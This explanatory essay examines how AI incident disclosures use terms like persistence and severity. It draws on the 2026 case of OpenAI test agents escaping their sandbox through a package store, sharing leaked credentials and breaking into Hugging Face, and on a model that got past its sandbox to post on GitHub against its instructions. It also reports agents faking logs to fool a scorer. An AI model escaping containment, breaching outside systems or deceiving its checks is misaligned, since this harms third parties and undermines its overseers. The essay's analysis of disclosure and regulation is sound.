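# How AI incident disclosures define persistence, autonomy and severity

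## What an AI incident disclosure is, and the main cases

An AI incident disclosure is a public account of an event in which an AI system did something harmful or unauthorised. Its author may be the system's developer, the affected party, or an outside investigator to whom the developer gave access. Few readers see the logs behind the account, so they depend on its wording, especially descriptions of the system as "persistent", its actions as "autonomous" and the event as "severe". Authors often leave these terms undefined, although each has more than one established meaning, with different implications for what the system did and might do again.

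In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published an account. They drew on different evidence and described the same events in different words.

### Agents, runs and sandboxes

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools and software, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can also take actions. The software around the model, called the harness, carries the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and usually adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt. The model's name alone does not identify what acted, because the harness can greatly change how the agent behaves. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily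 a model compromises computer infrastructure during a security evaluation. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

A run, or attempt, is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. A session is a continuous period of work with one retained context, meaning the text the model can still use. If a programmer gives a coding agent five tasks in one conversation, that is one session and five runs. In the OpenAI tests behind the July incident, each agent had a single task and its own software environment, so a run and a session were the same thing.

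The trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning and actions in a run. Developers also call it a rollout, or a transcript once it is saved, and the written reasoning in it is the chain of thought. Even the transcript can be incomplete. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside inquiry into the July events, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that an agent's environment sometimes reset partway through a run. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased recent activity from the transcript, but anything the agent had written to a shared service remained.

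Developers run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which code a model can run and whether its actions reach the outside world. OpenAI's sandboxes shared one opening, an internally hosted store of software packages called Artifactory, which could connect to the internet. OpenAI let agents use it to install software.

Developers train agents by rewarding success and measure them with scored tests. Both practices can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a reward or score in a way the developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post that accompanied the technical report, gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that repeatedly collects the same targets and never finishes the course. In a newer example from the post, an agent asked to recreate a software package found a way to reach the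 original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

The July incident centred on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous security work in its public products, to find out the most its models could do. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution.

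### Four kinds of document

A company that publishes a voluntary disclosure works from its own records and on its own schedule. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) rests on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder did on its machines, but said it could not tell which model was behind the actions. OpenAI later had the agents' chains of thought and training records, which no victim could have had. Both companies also had customers to reassure, and nobody outside could set a deadline for either. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report when AI executives pressed it for details, but had not given a date.

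Confidential reports go to an authority, such as the police or a regulator. The affected company or the developer writes them from the same internal records, and the public may learn only that a report exists. Hugging Face's disclosure, for example, mentions in one sentence that the company had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies. When a law requires a report, it also specifies who must send the report and what it must contain.

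In a third-party investigation, people outside the company examine the evidence and write up what they find. They have more control over their conclusions than over which evidence they see, because the developer holds the transcripts and decides which ones to share, for how long and under what conditions.

The last kind, the database entry, is usually the shortest. Editors of a public catalogue such as the AI Incident Database write a summary and may assign codes for the type of system and the type of harm. They work mostly from news reports and published disclosures and rarely see logs, so they have little evidence to correct a disclosure that uses a word loosely.

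### The Hugging Face incident, April to August 2026

The dates up to July 20 follow OpenAI's technical report unless another source appears.

- April 20: an agent wrote a file of its own to Artifactory, the first known case. OpenAI lists it only in the table of events at the end of the report; the narrative starts in May.
- May 8 to 26: an agent in training, stuck on a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach, tried to get to the internet through Artifactory and failed. On May 12 another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Such notes grew into a message board, and by May 26 agents had reached the internet. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this at about that time.
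- June 26 to July 7: agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring alert on June 27 led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that they need not stop it. Heavy agent activity knocked the service out on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its security evaluations on July 7.
- July 8 to 10: agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. One of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them there.
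- July 11 to 13: the intrusion proper. Agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 700 participating agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system" running on an unknown model. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.
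- July 19 and 20: an alert about odd activity in Artifactory led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which had by then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Among the agents' files the staff found Hugging Face credentials, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion, which is how the companies came to see that they might be investigating the same event.
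- July 21: OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the intrusion to its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release.
- July 28: Hugging Face released a much longer technical timeline, as Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a weblog, noted that day.
- August 5: OpenAI gave a talk on the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the order of events from the video.
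- August 26: OpenAI published its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues published theirs.

The early accounts needed correcting, which is normal for a disclosure written within days. One correction changed "pre-release model" to research prototype. The July 21 post also says that OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete, because the later chronology puts the discovery six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

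The incident's start date is also unclear. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the longer Hugging Face timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions and opens on July 9, two days before the agent first took data from a Hugging Face server. The timeline draws on logs from an outside code sandbox that the agent had used, so it includes some of the preparation. Wijk and colleagues start the incident with the ExploitGym runs launched on July 7 and treat what happened from June 26 as "precursor activity". OpenAI's table goes back to April, although OpenAI has found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on May 26 was connected with the July intrusion.

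### Scope and redaction in the August 26 reports

OpenAI's report covers the precursors, the intrusion, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the response, the planned repairs and how training contributed to the incident. OpenAI limits the report to technical lessons and is separately reviewing how its staff respond when a model misbehaves in training or testing, so the report gives hardly any explanation for the June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped to validate key findings. OpenAI does not say in the report what it left out, but it visibly omits the name of an affected storage service, which it calls "Organization 1".

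The other report has a narrower scope and is much more explicit about its limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period to be covered as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they reviewed dates from July 7 or later. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought.

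Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and (at OpenAI's request) whether the test itself contributed. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how far the security compromise extended.

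OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The noted removals include some quantities and some context on how the main model was trained and used. The private version had over a hundred verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, and the rest are paraphrased. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth roughly $400,000. The investigators did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they admit that this affected their judgment calls on drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

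A more serious weakness, to my mind the reader's main reason for caution, lies in the method.

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but do not rule it out.

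They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Where the two accounts agree on the events of July 7 to 13, that is some evidence that they are right, although both rely on data from OpenAI. The accounts disagree about whether the agents mainly wanted the test answers or information about the scoring. The only public source on the training is OpenAI, and the only public sources on the extent of the damage are the companies involved.

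OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to a research model "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". The report also uses "persistent" to describe an account on a server, in saying that on June 26 an agent used administrator access to Artifactory "to create a persistent local Artifactory user".

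## When an event counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether someone must have been harmed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the wording that public catalogues, the OECD and lawmakers use. Most definitions written for policy require actual harm, while broader ones also include events that could have caused harm but didn't. An event that doesn't meet the definition may never reach a catalogue or a regulator, regardless of how its developer describes it.

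### The definitions in use

The AI Incident Database has the loosest wording. It covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment if an AI system "is implicated". An allegation is enough, so an event can enter the database before anyone has established what happened.

A second public repository, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also accepts potential harm but is stricter about the form of the event. The event must be sudden, amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and become public. An event that a developer keeps secret doesn't count as an incident for AIAAIC until somebody reveals it.

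The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has separate names for harm that happened and harm that might have. Writing for it, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
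- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The notes to the definition greatly broaden the last item by counting financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. They also count harm done during development, before a system has any outside users.

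A serious AI incident involves the same categories of harm but requires a more severe outcome, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses and dangerous conditions that have not yet led to anything, such as a flaw in a system's design.

The Hugging Face intrusion and the months before it provide examples of a hazard, a near miss and an incident. The route from OpenAI's sandboxes to the internet through Artifactory, its package store, was a hazard before any agent tried it. In May an agent tried it and failed, which was a near miss. The intrusion itself, from July 11 to 13, was an incident. The July 4 outage of Artifactory is harder to classify. No one outside OpenAI is known to have been harmed by it, but if the downtime cost OpenAI money, the outage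 also meets the OECD definition of an incident, with OpenAI as the injured party.

The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", and a duty to report depends on that term. The OECD based its definition of a serious incident on a draft of the Act, so the two are similar. The Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's clause on rights requires a serious violation or a serious breach, but the Act's omits the word "serious", so on its face it covers any infringement.

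California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or their alteration or removal, if death or bodily injury results
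- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

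New York adopted this definition when it amended its RAISE Act. The wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is nearly identical to California's, and the bill became law on March 27, 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026). The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, a "safety incident" in that version could be a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

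### Harm, causation and conduct

Whether a harm counts as realised or potential depends on how the harm is defined. In July, agents read private data on Hugging Face's servers. If unauthorised access itself harms the data's owner, the harm was realised as soon as an agent opened the first file. If harm begins only when somebody misuses the data, much of the intrusion was a near miss.

The Record reported that Hugging Face first disclosed access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, with no sign of tampering in public models. A later, fuller list in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) includes five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to benchmark material, as well as internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped, but it had to investigate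 the intrusion and replace credentials, and the cost of that work is a financial harm. Under the OECD's notes, that harm is enough to make the event an incident, whether or not access alone would qualify.

Definitions also differ in how closely the harm has to follow from the AI system. The AI Incident Database requires the weakest connection, because a system can be "implicated" in an event that it did not cause. The OECD and EU texts include harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", which covers chains of events such as a model publishing a confidential file, a competitor copying it, and the owner losing sales. This wording also covers events to which people's decisions contributed, such as OpenAI's decision to run ExploitGym without its usual security filters.

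California's wording is stricter about causation. Misuse of weights must "result" in injury, and loss of control must be "causing" it. For a catastrophic risk, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model's own contribution was not material. Agents always act through other software, so a developer could try to blame the harness or the network. That would be a poor defence in the July case, because the models produced the commands that broke into the servers.

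A definition can also cover conduct without requiring any actual or potential harm. Applying this kind of test only requires establishing what the system did, while calling an event a hazard requires saying what injury could plausibly have followed. New York's earlier text and California's clause on deception combine the two approaches, because they count conduct only if it is also evidence of greater risk.

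Late in the drafting of SB 53, California's legislators limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The change was one of several that addressed opponents' concerns. An explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, reports that legislators added a condition of death or bodily injury to the clauses on model weights and loss of control. Without that condition, loss of control would have been reportable by itself.

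### California's clause on deception

The clause on deception is the only part of SB 53's definition that can apply before anyone suffers harm. It applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the model's conduct is evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

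In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to the Hugging Face intrusion within days of OpenAI's announcement. They concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it in California, New York or Illinois, where the law uses the same definition.

They were unsure whether the models' behavior counted as deception. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, which could qualify. But the models could also have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Better evidence came in August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigators found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception much easier to argue, but the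 clause also requires that the deception target the developer and serve to subvert its controls or monitoring. A log entry faked only to satisfy an automatic scorer might not qualify.

Commentators disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply. The text supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking on a set task. Their reading also gives the exclusion a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately test their models for deception, and they would have a reason to stop if a successful test could itself become a reportable incident.

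Arnold and Llerena consider the condition of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The intrusion caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. The harm was small, but the clause requires evidence of a risk, not the loss itself. Arnold and Llerena answer that most improvements in capability raise the risk in this sense. If that were enough, the condition would exclude very little. The statute gives no measure of "materially", so neither reading is clearly wrong.

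California's officials have taken the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their findings sixteen days later, so the evidence of faked logs was not yet public when he spoke. Later disclosures from Anthropic and Meta, two other AI developers, did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

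### Two cases under each definition

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a much smaller event from the same month, in which a model trained for long tasks had unexpected failures during limited internal use. The company paused access to the model and later restored it in part.

*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a weblog post by thezvi, describes one failure in more detail. The model was working on NanoGPT, a public project for training small language models, and had found an improvement to the training method. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's own instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the sandbox restrictions that blocked this. Nobody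 has reported an injury or a financial loss.

The table is based only on the wording of each definition, not on whether a law was in force at the time or applied to the system involved.

| Definition | Hugging Face intrusion | Results posted on GitHub | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Doubtful | "near harm" |
| AIAAIC | Yes | Doubtful; public, but hardly a loss or a crisis | "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" |
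| OECD incident | Yes, through the cost to Hugging Face | No, unless OpenAI lost money or had its rights infringed | "harm to property" |
| OECD serious incident | Probably not | No | "serious" |
| OECD hazard | Yes, for the worse harm that could have followed | Probably | "could plausibly lead" |
| EU serious incident | Unclear | No, on the reported facts | "serious"; obligations that protect fundamental rights |
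| SB 53 and amended RAISE | No, according to California's officials; arguable under the deception clause | No | "deceptive techniques"; "materially increased" |
| RAISE before its amendment | Probably | Arguable | "demonstrable evidence" |

The OECD's scheme does not fix the meaning of "serious". Perset and Aranda call the word highly dependent on context and leave each jurisdiction to define it. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's plain-language explainer, presents this flexibility as deliberate, because it gives governments common terms while letting them decide which events to address. As a result, two countries could adopt the same wording and classify the July intrusion differently. One might count the compromise of 41 production machines as serious harm to property, while the other might decide the harm was not serious because Hugging Face recovered.

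The EU's clause on fundamental rights is another way the intrusion could count as an incident. If any of the five customer datasets held personal data, the access might have infringed data protection law, and the clause does not require a finding of seriousness. Personal data would be unexpected in datasets of benchmark material, but the name does not rule it out.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The Assembly committee's analysis refers to models that operate in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer", and the July agents fit that description. They do not fit a stricter meaning, in which the developer can no longer regain control, because Hugging Face shut them out and OpenAI later contained them. The choice of meaning does not currently affect either case, since nobody was injured, but it would matter a great deal if California adopted Arnold and Llerena's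 proposal to make loss of control reportable even when no harm results.

The GitHub case does not count as an incident under SB 53 because the model's behavior is hard to call deceptive. The model got past a control, but it submitted its work openly on a public site and, as far as is known, misled no one. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply, since the model was in internal use. Under the OECD definition, the result depends on the value of what the model published. If OpenAI had wanted to keep the training method secret and lost money by its release, the post would be an incident with OpenAI as the victim.

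### Whether unrealised harm should count

The main argument for a broad definition is that near misses provide much of the same information as accidents, with less harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields monitor near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. OpenAI's experience supports this argument. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Arnold and Llerena add that a reporting duty limited to mass casualties or enormous losses mostly produces reports of events the government already knows about. They also object that deciding whether a model was deceptive, or whether risk has risen, often requires information that the report is supposed to supply.

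A report might not have prevented this intrusion. OpenAI's own responders let the evaluation continue after the June alert. A notice to a state office would have helped only if somebody there had understood it and acted quickly. Hugging Face would probably not have seen the notice, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. A broad definition therefore does little unless the receiving agency shares what it learns. Arnold and Llerena also recommend such sharing.

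Those who favour a narrow definition argue first that a company can be fined for misjudging a legal duty, so it needs to know in advance what the duty covers. An editor can use "could plausibly lead" to harm as a test because a catalogue loses little by including a doubtful event, but the test works poorly for a compliance department. A broad definition would also produce more reports to sort through. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside companies, where staff must sort through many automated alerts to find the genuine ones.

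However, a narrow definition is not always clear. "Death or bodily injury" is both narrow and clear, but the deception clause is narrow and very hard to apply. A rule that covered any model gaining unauthorised access to an outside company's computers would be broader and much easier to follow. OpenAI has moved some way towards such a test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, neither of which depends on an injury.

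Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such monitoring would fall most heavily on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. Arnold and Llerena suggest making reporting easier with short notices, periodic filing and aggregated figures, and reserving burdensome disclosures for a narrower class of events. The OECD's distinction between hazards and incidents would suit this arrangement, with a brief notice for a hazard and a full report for an incident.

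Companies that voluntarily disclose their failures attract scrutiny that silent companies avoid. When KQED reported on the intrusion in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. Readers could not tell whether the others had had no failures or had not disclosed them. Meta's disclosure came only weeks later.

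## The four meanings of persistence

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion uses "persistent" or a related word more than a dozen times without defining it. In some places the word describes a model that keeps trying, and in others an account that stays on a server. Other writers on agents use it for information that passes from one run to the next, and a reader may also take it to mean that a model misbehaves repeatedly. Each meaning would describe a different fact about an incident, with its own evidence and remedy.

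MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, defines the security meaning in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped by aim. One of those aims is persistence, which means to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". This definition doesn't depend on effort, so it covers an attacker who gets in at the first attempt and leaves a hidden account behind, but not one who tries for a month and never gets in.

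| Meaning | Definition | What would establish it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained effort | An agent keeps trying within a run after it fails or meets a block | A transcript that shows the block and further attempts at the same goal | Train agents to stop and report the obstacle; remove impossible tasks; monitor whole trajectories |
| Foothold | Access to a system survives restarts, changed passwords or other interruptions | An account, key or program that still gives access after an interruption | Delete accounts, replace keys, rebuild machines |
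| Carry-over | A later or parallel run uses information, access or plans that another run left | A record of one run leaving the item and of another run using it | Isolate runs from each other and clear shared storage |
| Recurrence | The same behaviour reappears in separate runs that share no information | Repeated runs under stated conditions, with no channel between them | Change the model's training, or the conditions that prompt the behaviour |

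Deleting an account and teaching a model to give up sooner solve different problems, so a company that applies the wrong remedy leaves its problem in place.

### The word in the August 26 reports

Most of OpenAI's uses of the term fit one row of the table. When OpenAI describes a model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent", it means sustained effort. OpenAI also says it trained this model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". Since it lists the two separately, persistence here doesn't include sharing work with other agents.

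The "persistent local Artifactory user" of June 26 is a foothold. It matches MITRE's Create Account technique, in which an attacker makes a new account to keep access without having to leave a remote-control program on the machine. OpenAI's narrative mentions one such user, while its table of events lists two, which agents created nine minutes apart. Agents also gained another foothold by installing add-ons in Artifactory that gave them what OpenAI calls "persistent application-level control".

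In the July 9 entry, "persistent" has a weaker meaning. Agents could run commands on an outside machine, but only one at a time. They did not yet have "a persistent shell", which is a command line whose connection stays open between commands. That connection could still disappear at the next restart, so it would not meet MITRE's definition.

The statement that agents "can persist across tasks" is harder to classify. Each agent in the July tests had a single task, so none of them went on to another. In the same sentence OpenAI mentions agents sharing discoveries and building on one another's progress, so carry-over is the best reading. But a reader could easily take it to mean that one agent pursues a private aim from task to task, which is a much more alarming claim and one the July events give no example of.

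OpenAI also warns of "persistent, coordinated, AI-assisted cyber operations" by future attackers. "Persistent" could refer here to long campaigns or to lasting access, and it's unclear from the context which is meant.

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, call the main model the "highly-persistent internal model" (HPIM) and say in a footnote that the term is OpenAI's. They use the term as a name. They could not run the model themselves, and OpenAI redacted some context about its training and use. A news story that cites both reports for the model's persistence therefore has only one source for it, OpenAI.

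Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The split depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, so it isn't enough on its own to support the label. If OpenAI launched twenty times as many on the research model, agents on the two models could have been equally likely to join.

### Evidence of sustained effort

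OpenAI's report has two statistics on the subject, the first of which concerns difficulty. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That means an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved.

The second meaning concerns effort. OpenAI gave its agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem, and some allowances were far larger than customers can get. It found that an agent's chance of joining the message board and the attack "could rise" with the difficulty of the task and the number of reasoning tokens.

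Together these figures are good evidence that agents turned to the board when they could not finish their work, but much weaker evidence that they were unusually willing to continue. An agent with a solvable task may solve it and stop, so it has less time to come across a message board than an agent that works on an impossible task until it gives up or its allowance runs out. Unsolved tasks would therefore dominate the board even if every agent had the same moderate determination.

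Larger allowances create the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work. Its chance is about 10% over ten hours and about 40% over fifty, though it is no more determined in the last hour than in the first. OpenAI describes the finding in terms of how long the model "was allowed to work". Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the result came from the time allowed and how much from the model's willingness to use it. The report's most direct claim about willingness is that OpenAI's models rarely "gave up" on any ExploitGym task, but OpenAI gives no figure for this.

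The transcripts are better evidence, at least for individual agents. Wijk and colleagues followed the agent that started the main board, which called itself PHASEONE10841. About seven hours after finding it could create entries in Artifactory, the agent had concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way, because the software discarded the output of the bug it was supposed to use. It then wrote to other agents for help and kept looking for ways to pass. This is sustained effort as defined in the table, because the agent recognised that it was blocked and continued trying.

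The agents were partly blocked by a false belief. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce valid flags without solving their tasks. But they thought a scorer would read their transcripts and reject such flags, and they spent days on ways to deceive it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

Sustained effort doesn't explain some of the agents' behavior. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent pursuing only its own assignment would have refused. "Highly persistent" is at best a partial explanation for the intrusion, because it leaves out the role of cooperation.

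### Tests that separate effort from opportunity

Since August 2026, several research papers have defined persistence and varied it in experiments. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) defines it as "the tendency to keep working until a task is complete". Developers instil this tendency deliberately, through prompts and training, because it improves performance on long tasks. The paper's experiments used tasks that an agent could not complete without breaking the rules. Adding a harness that pushed for completion raised the rate of rule violations from 38.9% to 68.8%, pooled over three models with publicly available weights.

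The weights stayed the same, so the harness caused the increase. The persistence that a disclosure attributes to a model may therefore come partly from standing instructions someone wrote.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes such a harness in detail. In the condition without persistence, the agent receives only the task, and the episode ends when the agent stops. In the other condition, the harness keeps its usual instructions to finish the work, adds a sentence to the task urging the agent not to leave it unfinished, and sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops early. The harness marks these reminders as its own so that the agent doesn't mistake them for a user's permission. Every model gets the same sentences and the same limit, so the models can be compared.

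The design does not fully remove the confound, because a reminder gives an agent more time as well as more encouragement. But each reminder also marks a point where the agent chose to stop, so counting the reminders needed would measure willingness in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) has the most precise measures. It studies coding agents that meet a fault they cannot fix, and marks the step *t\** at which an agent has seen enough evidence to know that it is blocked. The tool calls after that step, including failed and refused ones, are *N*<sub>post</sub>. With a budget of *B* steps, the share of the remaining budget that the agent uses is

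*S* = *N*<sub>post</sub> / (*B* − *t\**).

If an agent has 80 steps, learns at step 20 that it is blocked, and makes 30 more calls, then *S* is 30 divided by the 60 remaining steps, or one half. The paper separately records whether the agent ended voluntarily or hit the limit. An agent that hits the limit might have continued much longer, so its count is a minimum.

In the July transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them. The length of those runs therefore can't show when the agents would have given up.

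Repeated attempts can also be innocent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail that blocks an agent's tool calls when they break a rule. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct forbidden actions, or about 1.9 attempts each. When the guardrail explained its refusals, this fell to 1.4, and agents were more likely to meet the missing requirement, such as getting a confirmation, and then make the call properly. Some of the retries happened because agents had not been told why their calls were blocked, so a developer can reduce them with a better error message.

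### The model that posted to GitHub

The clearest published example of sustained effort is a case OpenAI described on July 20, 2026. A model spent an hour getting past its sandbox to submit NanoGPT results to GitHub, although its instructions allowed it to post them only on Slack. OpenAI describes the model as able to "continue working toward an objective through repeated attempts over a long period of time" and writes that earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission.

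The comparison with earlier models is informative, but it does not separate persistence from capability. OpenAI writes that those models were "less persistent" and also that they did not find a weakness, but it does not say how long they tried. A model that stops after searching for fifty minutes and finding nothing is less capable but perhaps hardly less persistent, whereas one that stops at the first refusal is less persistent however capable it is.

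*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* groups this case with the Hugging Face intrusion, saying that in both cases the rules made the agent's objective impossible. That is true here only if the objective was to make a submission on GitHub. If the objective was to report the results as instructed, the model could have met it by posting to Slack. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one its user had overruled.

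Poor memory is another possible explanation. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. OpenAI does not say whether the model in this case forgot the "only to Slack" instruction or remembered it and worked around it, and the two problems need different fixes.

The case does not establish that the misconduct carried over. The search, the escape and the submission all belong to one run, and OpenAI reports no later run that used the same weakness. The training method in the submission did carry over. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite the submission. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the benchmark. A later agent therefore used information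 left by the first, but that information was an openly published and properly credited way of training small language models. Because misconduct and ordinary technical information can both carry over, a disclosure that reports carry-over needs to specify what was carried.

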